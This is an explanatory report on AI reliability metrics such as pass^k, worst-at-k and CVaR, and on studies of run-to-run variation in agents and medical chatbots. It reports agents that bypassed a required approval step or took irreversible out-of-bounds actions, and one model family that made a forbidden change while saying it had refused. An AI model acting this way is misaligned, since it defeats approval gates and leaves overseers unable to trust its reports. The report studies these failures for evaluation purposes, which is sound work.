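pass^k can also widen a gap that looks trivial on average. A model that the researchers behind *GRADUS* trained by reinforcement learning averaged 89% on τ²-bench, one point behind Claude Opus 4.5, but its pass^3 was 78%, four points behind.

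Two models in Li and colleagues' results resemble the steady and erratic systems. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%. Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs and 147 in none, and its results varied on the other 129. Kimi-K3 solved 68 tasks in every run and 31 in none, and its results varied on the other 408. Kimi-K3 therefore has a much higher pass@20 (93.9% against 71.0%) but a much lower pass^20 (13.4% against 45.6%). A company that compared only the averages would learn almost nothing about this difference.

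### Outcome consistency

pass^k combines two things, how often a system succeeds and how much its results vary. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of the variation alone. Their *outcome consistency* starts from the variance within a task, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if p is 0 or 1, 0.64 if p is 0.9, and 0 if p is 0.5. The steady system scores 1, the erratic system scores 0.04, and the system with p = 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.3 on the rest scores 0.40. Another way to read the number is as twice the chance that two runs of the same task have the same outcome, minus one. Two runs of the erratic system agree 52% of the time, which is barely better than two coin tosses.

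A system that always fails also scores 1, so nobody should use outcome consistency to choose a system without also knowing its average score.

Rabanser and colleagues present the measure as separating unreliability from capability, but it does so only partly. They describe dividing by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, but their formula divides by 0.25 at every accuracy. As a result, a system with average accuracy m can't score below (2m − 1)². A score of 0.81 is therefore the worst possible at 95% accuracy but quite good at 50%. One alternative is to divide the average within-task variance by m(1 − m) before subtracting from 1. This gives the share of total variance that lies between tasks, which is 1 for any steady system and 0 for any erratic one. It is undefined for a system that always succeeds or always fails.

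The score also comes out too high when evaluators estimate it from a few runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, replacing p with the observed success rate. A rate based on K runs has variance p(1 − p)/K, and squaring turns that variance into a positive error. On average, the estimate for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The error is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5, where it adds 0.2 to the score with five runs. For example, a system that tosses a fair coin on each task has a true value of 0. In five runs, it gets 0 or 5 successes with probability 2/32, scoring 1; 1 or 4 successes with probability 10/32, scoring 0.36; and 2 or 3 successes with probability 20/32, scoring 0.04. Its average score is therefore 0.2.

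The corrected score is 1 − (1 − reported score) × K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, a reported 0.81 becomes about 0.76 and a reported 0.55 becomes about 0.44. The correction doesn't change the order of the systems if they all had the same number of runs. But without it, someone could lower a system's score just by running it more times. The coin-tossing system, for example, would score about 0.05 with 20 runs instead of 0.2 with five.

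### Worst-at-k for graded answers

Many answers are partly right. A grader might give a medical answer 0.7 out of 1 for naming the right treatment but leaving out a warning. *Worst-at-k* extends pass^k to partial scores. It is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. If three doctors each ask a system the same question, worst-at-3 is the expected score of the worst answer among the three.

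Suppose five answers to one question score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.64. To estimate worst-at-2, list every pair and average the lower scores. There are ten pairs. The 0.2 is the lower score in four of them, the 0.6 in three, the 0.7 in two and the 0.8 in one:

(4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.48

For worst-at-3 there are ten groups of three. The 0.2 is the lowest in six, the 0.6 in three and the 0.7 in one:

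(6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.37

In general, sort the n scores from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Score xᵢ is the lowest in a group of k whenever the other k − 1 members come from the n − i scores above it, so

worst-at-k = [C(n−1, k−1)·x₁ + C(n−2, k−1)·x₂ + … + C(k−1, k−1)·xₙ₋ₖ₊₁] / C(n,k)

*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training language models to simplify mathematical proofs, derives the matching formula for the highest of k scores and shows that it is correct on average. Reversing the sign of every score turns it into the formula for the lowest. If the scores are all 0 or 1, the lowest of k is 1 only when all k runs succeed, so worst-at-k becomes pass^k.

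In 2025, OpenAI popularised this kind of worst-answer test with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, then applied the test to six models, collecting ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases. They drew k of the ten scores at random and recorded the lowest. The formula above averages the lowest score over every possible draw, which avoids the extra noise of random drawing.

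Wang and colleagues treat a low worst-at-k as a sign of instability, but a model that scores 0.1 on every answer has a worst-at-k of 0.1 and is perfectly stable. A decline in worst-at-k as k increases doesn't mean much either, because it always happens unless the scores are identical. The size of the drop below the mean is more informative. In the five-answer example, worst-at-3 is 0.27 below the mean, while a model that always scored 0.64 would have no drop.

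### Why the lowest score seen is a poor floor

The simplest floor is the lowest score in the whole test, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose 10% of a system's answers to a question score 0.2 and the other 90% score 0.8. The chance of seeing at least one bad answer is 41% in 5 runs, 88% in 20 runs and 99.5% in 50 runs. The expected lowest score therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.27 to 0.20 even though the system hasn't changed, so a vendor could report a higher floor by testing its product less.

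Fixing k makes results comparable between testers who do different numbers of runs. If everyone reports worst-at-5, a tester with 5 runs and a tester with 50 are both estimating the same value, 0.55, but the tester with 50 runs gets a more precise estimate. The lowest of n runs is an estimate of worst-at-n, so a lowest score of 0.27 means little unless the reader knows it came from 20 runs.

### CVaR and the share of runs above a threshold

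CVaR, the average over a stated worst *fraction* of runs, also avoids the problem, because the fraction stays the same however many runs there are. The estimate for the worst 20% of runs is the average of the lowest fifth of the scores. For the five scores above, that is 0.2. For the worst 40%, it is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.4. If the fraction doesn't come to a whole number of runs, the last run counts in part. The worst 30% is one and a half runs, so the average is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33.

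This estimate settles down as the number of runs grows, but small samples tend to make CVaR look slightly better than it is. In the example with 10% bad answers, the worst fifth is half bad and half good, so the true CVaR is 0.50. Five runs give 0.55 on average, because the worst fifth of five runs is just the lowest score. Fifty runs give almost exactly 0.50.

The *share of runs above a threshold* is simpler still. If a hospital considers an answer usable only when it scores above 0.65, three of the five answers qualify, so the share is 60%. The threshold turns graded work into passes and failures, so evaluators can also calculate pass^k. Three of the ten pairs contain two usable answers, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. However, a score of 0.64 counts the same as a score of zero, and moving the threshold slightly can change the result a lot. Evaluators should therefore choose the threshold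 before they see the scores.

These measures can rank systems differently. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a simulated online service that returned errors and duplicates. The score, from 0 to 1, reflected both the share of the correct records that an agent submitted and the share of its submissions that were correct. Each model had 50 runs, ten on each of five tasks.

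| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Lowest of 50 runs | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs reaching 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The means are almost equal. Haiku is better on the lowest score and CVaR, while GPT-5 is better on the share of runs reaching 0.9. Haiku often fell a little short but never failed badly. GPT-5 usually did very well but on rare occasions submitted nothing of value. Its ten worst runs averaged 0.720, so at most two of them scored zero, and the lowest score alone would make GPT-5 look much worse than it was. Someone who can fix a few missing records might prefer Haiku, and someone who needs a nearly complete set might prefer GPT-5.

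Zhang and colleagues pooled runs from all five tasks before finding the worst fifth. Pooling is common, but it doesn't separate the effect of bad runs from that of hard tasks. The steady and erratic systems both have a pooled CVaR of 0 for the worst 20% of runs, because 40% of each system's runs fail. They also have the same share of runs above any threshold. Calculating CVaR within each task and then averaging over tasks distinguishes them. The steady system gets 0.60, because even its worst runs on the 60 tasks it can do are successes, and the erratic system gets 0.

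### What each measure shows and hides

Random grading mistakes lower pass^k more than they lower the average. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of a perfect system's runs at random, the system's average is 98%, but its pass^8 is only 85%, because each of the eight runs is another chance for a mistake. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of tasks instead, as can happen with automatic scoring, both measures are 98%. Worst-at-k has the same weakness as pass^k, since one unfairly low mark can become the lowest score in many groups.

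In the table, the lowest score, CVaR and the threshold share come from the pooled runs of all 100 tasks, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 | How often single runs succeed | Whether the same tasks fail each time |
| pass@8 | 0.60 | 0.999 | How often at least one of eight attempts works | Failures, and the cost of finding the good attempt |
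| pass^8 | 0.60 | 0.017 | How often eight attempts all work | The difference between one failure and eight |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 | Whether repeated runs end the same way | Whether they end in success |
| Worst-at-8 | 0.60 | 0.017 | The lowest score to expect in eight answers | Whether a low figure comes from variation or from poor answers throughout |
| Lowest score in the test | 0 | 0 | The worst result anyone has seen so far | How rare it was, and how many runs it took to find |
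| CVaR, worst 20% of runs | 0 | 0 | How bad the poor results are on average | Whether they come from hard tasks or unlucky runs |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | How often the work is usable | How far the rest fall short |

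## How much do AI agents vary when they repeat a task?

In recent studies, agents that attempted the same task five times both succeeded and failed on a fifth to two thirds of tasks, depending on the agent and the test. Average scores showed little of this variation, typically changing by only a point or two when researchers repeated a whole test.

Rabanser and colleagues presented the broadest of these studies at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions, tools that failed 20% of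 the time and data in altered formats, and asked them after each task how confident they were.

### Five attempts at each airline task

Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the study's online dashboard, gives 13 agents outcome-consistency scores between 0.31 and 0.77. These scores appear to predate a correction in the published paper, which credits four readers with spotting a mistake in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency. Every score is a multiple of 1/26, as if each task counted as 1 when all five runs agreed and 0 when they didn't. The published formula gives partial credit, so a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

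If so, the 0.77 in the old table means that all five runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. This also puts limits on pass^5. The best agent succeeded in 108 of its 130 runs. Between 6 and 24 of those successes came from the six tasks with mixed results, so it must have solved between 17 and 20 tasks in all five runs. Its pass^5 was therefore between 65% and 77%, while its average score was 83%.

Two other agents averaged 80.8% and 78.5%, which most buyers would treat as a tie. The first got the same result in all five runs on 17 tasks, and the second did so on 13. By the same reasoning, the first agent's pass^5 was at least 54% and the second's was at most 50%. Each task counts for nearly four percentage points in a test this small, so the gap might not appear in a larger test.

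Partial credit can only raise a score, so the tracker's higher scores, 0.55 to 0.87, don't prove that newer agents are more consistent.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more. A simpler explanation is that weak agents are consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks, as the tracker's least accurate agent did. The least accurate agent in the old table averaged 32.1% accuracy but had the second-highest consistency.

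### Order, wording and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions agents took in each run. Agents chose similar types of action each time but varied more in the order. On the airline tasks, similarity between runs was 0.82 to 0.89 for the mix of actions and 0.70 to 0.79 for their sequence, where 1 means identical. The sequence score is based on how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into another. Much of this variation is probably harmless, since an agent can look up a booking before or after it looks up the flight, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

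Rewording the instructions affected some models far more than others, while most handled failing tools and altered data formats well, which surprised the researchers. In the airline table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the most sensitive agent kept only 74% of its accuracy after rewording, and several lost almost nothing. The measure slightly understates robustness. It divides accuracy after rewording by accuracy before and caps the result at 1, so an agent whose accuracy varied only by chance would score a little below 1 on average. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a much smaller study with only two runs in each condition, found that success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when instructions contained paraphrases, distractions and mid-task corrections.

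Recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, the ability to give successes more confidence than failures, has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. One airline agent had a calibration score of 0.82 but almost no discrimination, since a randomly chosen success had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure only 52% of the time. A user could have estimated roughly how often it failed from its confidence scores, but the scores would have been almost no help in predicting when.

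### Has reliability improved more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. They found that reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

The formula for the overall score makes some of this lag likely in advance. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, so they have little room to improve there. Two thirds of the consistency score comes from the agents' actions and their use of time and money, which hardly differ between agents on the airline tasks. Only the remaining third measures whether runs end in the same result.

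Comparing distances from a perfect score is fairer. Between the least and most accurate agents in the old airline table, the failure rate falls from 68% to 17%, a factor of four, while the shortfall in overall reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.12, a factor of about 2.6. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it looks in a chart of the raw scores. The near absence of progress on GAIA is harder to attribute to the way scores are compared.

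The researchers also note that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, repeating all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified ten times in each set-up, for a total of 60,000 runs. The tasks are real software bugs, and automatic tests check the fixes. In every comparison, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the normal setting. The accuracy of one model, DeepSWE, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero with one of the scaffolds.

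### How averages hide the changes

Within each of the twelve set-ups, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A claimed improvement of two or three points is therefore doubtful if it rests on a single run. Many tasks changed result between runs, even though the overall scores differed by only a few points.

With its best-scoring set-up, DeepSWE averaged 34.4% on a 500-task test, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks. If tasks vary independently, the variance of the number solved is 7.5², or about 56, and equals the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the probability of solving a given task. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so two complete runs should disagree on about 112 tasks. Their totals usually differ by only about ten, because the tasks that only one run solves are nearly offset by those that only the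 other solves.

In the repeated runs, DeepSWE's pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9% and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%, so it would get mixed results on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% with its better scaffold and would get mixed results on about 27%.

Newer models on longer tasks vary just as much. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and had each agent attempt each one five times. They sorted the results into three bands (pass, partial or fail) and counted the tasks on which an agent's results fell into more than one band. They left out runs that failed for outside reasons, such as exhausted credit. They tested five models in their main study and added three later ones. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval,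 a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

| Agent's model | Tasks that changed band (of 50) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 22% | 13–35% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 12 | 24% | 14–37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 14 | 28% | 18–42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (added later) | 14 | 28% | 18–42% |
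| Claude Opus 5.5 (added later) | 19 | 38% | 26–52% |
| Grok 4.7 (added later) | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 46% | 33–60% |

For the five models in the main study, the average change from the original score across all tasks was 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents tended to score lower when they repeated tasks they had passed and higher when they repeated tasks they had failed. Much of this is unavoidable, since a passing result can only move to a different score band by getting worse. But it also means that a list of the tasks an agent has passed once will overstate what it can do again.

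The amount of variation also differed between rounds of testing. In an earlier round of repeats on 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 changed band on only 25% of them. The researchers drew the 50 tasks for the second round from those 87, and a random draw should have included about 13 tasks on which the model had changed band. In the second round, it did so on 23. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so something else may have differed between the two rounds. Sediqin and colleagues report both results without choosing between them.

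Five agents also attempted Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks done through a computer's command line, five times each. Depending on the agent, they passed between 27% and 42% of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in later runs. Newer versions weren't always more consistent. Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam.

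### Harmful actions that don't repeat

It would help if dangerous failures kept happening on the same tasks, because people could then work around them. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) looked for dangerous failures in 2,128 runs of nine models on simulated office systems. He compared the database before and after each run to check whether the agent had taken an out-of-bounds action that nobody could properly undo, such as deleting records outside its task.

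In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before advancing a change to a computer system. Llama-3.3-70B went ahead without approval in 12 of 16 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 12 of 32, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. No model did damage on every run of any task. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the first phase, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average.

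Khurdi then tested three models he had held back. Five combinations produced damage, at rates of 12/16, 10/16, 4/16, 12/32 and 4/32, so a single run would have missed the problem 57.5% of the time on average. He had decided beforehand to count this figure as confirmation only if he had at least eight combinations, and he reports that he fell short. The study's title is broader than its evidence, because ordinary failures often do repeat, as the weakest Princeton agent shows, and Khurdi's result concerns only damage on 20 tasks. Still, his finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by listing the tasks it can't be trusted with.

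### Randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested possible causes of this variation one at a time, using OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A strong agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but about 36% in all ten.

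The first experiment removed the models' own randomness by running three smaller models at temperature zero, with a fix like the one Thinking Machines had used to stop batch size from affecting the arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The two that improved still solved some tasks in only some of the runs. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer the model was operating. Making the agent follow the same written plan in every run didn't reliably help either.

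Cosmetic changes to the desktop can make an agent less reliable, even when they have nothing to do with the task. When researchers made such changes, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share also fell, though by an amount that chance could explain, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. An instruction may have several reasonable readings when the grader accepts only one, so the team rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. The last column below is pass^3 divided by the average score, which gives the chance that, if one run of a task succeeded, the other two did too.

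| Model | Instructions | Average score | pass^3 | Other two runs also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | clarified | 68.1% | 57.6% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | original | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | clarified | 73.1% | 67.3% | 92% |
| Kimi 2.5 | original | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Kimi 2.5 | clarified | 55.5% | 38.2% | 69% |

With the clarifications, GPT-5 and Claude became both more successful and more repeatable. Kimi solved more tasks, but its successes were no more likely to repeat. The team wrote the clarifications while looking at the grading code, so the gains are probably larger than an ordinary user could get by writing more carefully. In a later experiment, a simulated user told the agent what it had got wrong and let it retry up to five times. This raised pass^3 to between 63% and 71% for all three models, more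 than retries without that explanation did. The simulated user had access to the grader's results, so these gains are also probably larger than an ordinary user could get.

Agents also vary because they choose different plans. To test this, the team collected several runs of each task, had a model write a plan based on what had worked and failed, and gave the agent that plan for its next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were based on incomplete feedback, because Claude often worked by writing code and the effects of that code were hard for the reviewing model to see.

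An agent's plans start to differ early in repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, results varied most on tasks that needed several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make, such as which application to open first. On one SaaS-Bench task, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them couldn't repeat it.

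Some differences between runs matter more than others. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only look something up, and compares the number of each in an agent's run with the number in a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on τ-bench's airline tasks, each extra mismatch in state-changing actions cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra mismatch in lookups. The contrast is partly built into the test, because τ-bench grades the final database, which lookups don't alter. But it suggests that a company worried about variation should concentrate on the 14–18% of steps that change records, and that a different order of lookups isn't much cause for concern.

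### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

If clearer instructions make agents more repeatable, some of the measured variation comes from the test. Based on an audit of τ-bench by Cuadron and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues count 24 of its 50 airline tasks as faulty, so their study uses only the other 26.

Some answer keys broke the test's own rules. One airline key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. In the shop tasks, the audit found a key that required exchanging a product for the identical product, which the policy forbids. Other shop instructions were vague, such as telling the agent to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had several.

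The highest accuracy is 58.8% on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks, and 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks. Predictability and safety scores also improved for almost every agent. The improvement in calibration makes particular sense, because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is rightly sure of a correct answer.

Removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency. In the old tables, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.72 on the full set and from 0.31 to 0.77 on the sound tasks, probably because faulty tasks can push consistency either way. An agent that does a task correctly five times but is graded against a wrong answer key fails all five times, which counts as perfect consistency. An agent that has to guess between two credit cards may pass on some runs and fail on others, which looks like unreliability even though nobody could have known the expected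 answer.

Dropping almost half the tasks also makes every remaining result less precise. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The code page for a later version, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes that draw on their analysis. Earlier results, including GPT-4o's pass^8 of just under 25% in the shop, partly reflect faults in the original tasks.

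### When the scaffold does the work

Zhang and colleagues used ComtradeBench, a trade-record test, to compare GPT-5 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The test originally showed no useful differences between models. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8.

The scaffold was part of the reason, because it retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the model little to decide. The grader was the other part, because it checked the format of a submission and the agent's own description of it but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records, and an empty file with well-formed paperwork scored 0.648.

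Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the grader separately, testing seven models on one task. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so even a grader that checked the records couldn't distinguish between them. Without the scaffold's help, the models behaved differently, but the original grader still gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions that contained no correct records. The scores spread across the full range from 0 to 1 only when the team changed both.

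The researchers say the scaffold hides differences between models, which is fair if the aim is to measure models. But with the original scaffold and the new grader, all seven models got full marks, including Llama. For someone buying the complete system, the scaffold had removed Llama's unreliability on that task, not just concealed it. The old grader can't be defended in the same way, since no buyer wants invented records.

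After the repair, the team tested eight models on five tasks, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a mean of 0.974 and a lowest score of 0.824. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fourth by mean, and its lowest score was 0.787. GPT-4o came fifth, with a mean of 0.805, but its lowest score was 0.00. Each of the ten runs had its own set of faults and duplicate records, so the conditions weren't strictly identical.

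GPT-4o's results on the task with duplicate records were either perfect or worthless, and the researchers found out why by running it 30 more times. The model kept asking for page 0, one off from the correct page number. It tried a different number at some point in all 14 successful runs, but in none of the 16 failures. The variation in scores looked random but came from one mistake, which a developer could fix with a line of instructions or a better error message.

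Scaffolds can change the scores on other tests too. On 15 τ-bench tasks, switching among the test's four built-in scaffolds changed one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Each task had only one run, so chance could explain a shift of that size. The coding study has stronger evidence, with ten runs of 500 tasks for each set-up. With one scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, about twice DeepSWE's 31.4%. The two models were nearly equal with the other scaffold, at 34.9% and 34.4%. Repeating either test with only one scaffold would not have revealed these differences.

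### Why one wrong grade can change a minimum

A single grading error can change the lowest score much more than the mean, because the mean is averaged over all the runs. If a grader had wrongly given zero to one of Claude Haiku 4.5's 50 runs, its mean would have dropped from 0.924 to about 0.905. Its CVaR for the worst 20% of runs would have dropped from 0.799 to about 0.71, slightly below GPT-5's. Its lowest score would have dropped from 0.787 to zero, eliminating the clearest difference between Haiku and GPT-4o.

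If a grader is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, its errors can also cancel out in an average, but not in a minimum. One harsh mistake is enough to lower the minimum, while a generous mistake raises it only if it falls on the worst run. More testing makes this worse. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of runs at random, the chance of at least one false zero is 5% in five runs and 39% in 50.

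A faulty task can also make a model's lowest score misleading, even without any randomness. Zhang and colleagues excluded one ComtradeBench task because it required a submission of 750 records, more than the models could write out in one go. Every model they ran on it scored badly. If they had kept the task, even the best models would have had their lowest score on it, for a reason unrelated to how the models handle errors.

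Graders can also miss a bad result. Khurdi found that one family of models made the forbidden change to the computer system while reporting that it had refused. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded those runs as safe, and the worst case would have looked fine. Sediqin and colleagues ran their benchmark's grading code five times on the same saved work and got the same verdict on all 108 tasks, so the changes they measured didn't come from inconsistent grading. But a grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, as happened when τ-bench's answer keys were wrong. It's worth having a person read the lowest-scoring run and check what happened before anyone reports its score.

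## How much do AI systems vary on medical questions?

When researchers asked AI systems the same medical questions several times, the share of questions that got the same answer every time ranged from a third to all. Answers to yes-or-no questions tend to be more consistent than open-ended advice, though the studies differ in too many ways to single out one cause.

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, chose four decisions on which hospital doctors often disagree:

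- A man with heart failure has a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. A transfusion would treat his anaemia but could overload him with fluid. Should he have one today?
- A woman takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Doctors have just sealed a bleeding ulcer, and she wants to go home. Should she restart the drug before she leaves?
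- A man has recovered from pneumonia and is eager to go home, but a blood test of his kidney function has worsened slightly overnight. Should he leave today?
- A woman at high risk of clots has to stop her blood thinner before a procedure on her arteries. Should she have a short-acting substitute in the meantime, which doctors call bridging?

The researchers asked each of six systems every question five times, in a new conversation each time and with default settings. The systems were GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. All date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

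Of the 24 combinations of system and dilemma, 12 produced the same recommendation all five times, six split four to one, and six split three to two. In a four-to-one split, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of answers conflict, and in a three-to-two split, 6 of the 10 do. A doctor who asked the same system the same question twice would therefore have received opposite advice about 25% of the time:

(6 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6) / 24 = 0.25

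Landon and colleagues report consistency as the share of runs that gave the majority answer. Their lowest value was 0.60, which is the minimum possible with five runs and two options, and is below the 0.69 that coin flips would average.

Some of the reversals may be smaller than they look. The researchers counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so a model near the middle could reverse its recommendation with only a slight change in its answer. For the patient, though, a reversal is still the difference between a transfusion and no transfusion. None of the systems' answers mentioned that the case was a judgment call.

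### Why some medical answers are steadier

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier answers to questions that also had no right answer, so the lack of a right answer may not fully explain the variation. The researchers wrote 60 short ethical dilemmas and asked five models to answer each one yes or no, three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, though Claude refused one question all three times. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on 95% of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%.

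Several things could explain the difference from the hospital dilemmas. Mitsuyama and colleagues set the temperature to zero, used mostly newer models and required a yes or no at the start of the response. Landon and colleagues asked what the model would do and why, so small differences in reasoning could lead to different conclusions. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B was the oldest of the five. The models' confidence didn't reliably indicate their stability either, since Gemini reported the highest typical confidence and Claude the lowest, but Claude was more stable than Gemini.

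The best evidence on how the form of a task affects variation comes from *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The study used ChatGPT-5.5 to help surgeons prepare to discuss the costs of a knee replacement. In one task, the model read a patient's records and decided whether each of 17 labels applied, such as "age 75 or over" or "infection risk". In the other, it wrote a checklist of points for the surgeon to raise. The researchers ran both tasks three times for each of the same 24 patients.

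Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of labeling decisions. The three runs' checklists covered similar shares of the points that experts considered necessary (82.8%, 83.9% and 83.3%), but not always the same points. Only 70% of the necessary points appeared in all three checklists, while 25% appeared in one or two and 5% appeared in none.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. A model that applied labels at random to about a quarter of cases, roughly the rate here, would agree with itself 63% of the time. A model that included each necessary point at random 83% of the time would agree with itself on 72% of the points. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. The labels score about 0.9 and the checklist points about 0.4, a much wider gap than the one between the raw percentages.

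Many of the labels have a written definition, and for some the answer is a single number in the record. For the checklist, the model had to combine scattered information and select the points worth raising. Ma and colleagues suspect that output varies more on this kind of task, and they emphasize the variability of their results more than the stability. They also looked for unsafe content, such as telling the surgeon that extra costs were unlikely for a patient with a severe deformity. In 3 of the 24 cases, unsafe content appeared in some runs but not in others.

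| Task | Runs | Form of answer | Same result in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital dilemmas, six systems | 5 | Advice, which the researchers read as yes or no | 50% |
| Ethical dilemmas, five models | 3 | Yes or no | 85–100%, depending on the model |
| Knee-replacement labels, one model | 3 | Yes or no | 94% |
| Knee-replacement checklist points, one model | 3 | Free text | 75% (always present or always absent) |

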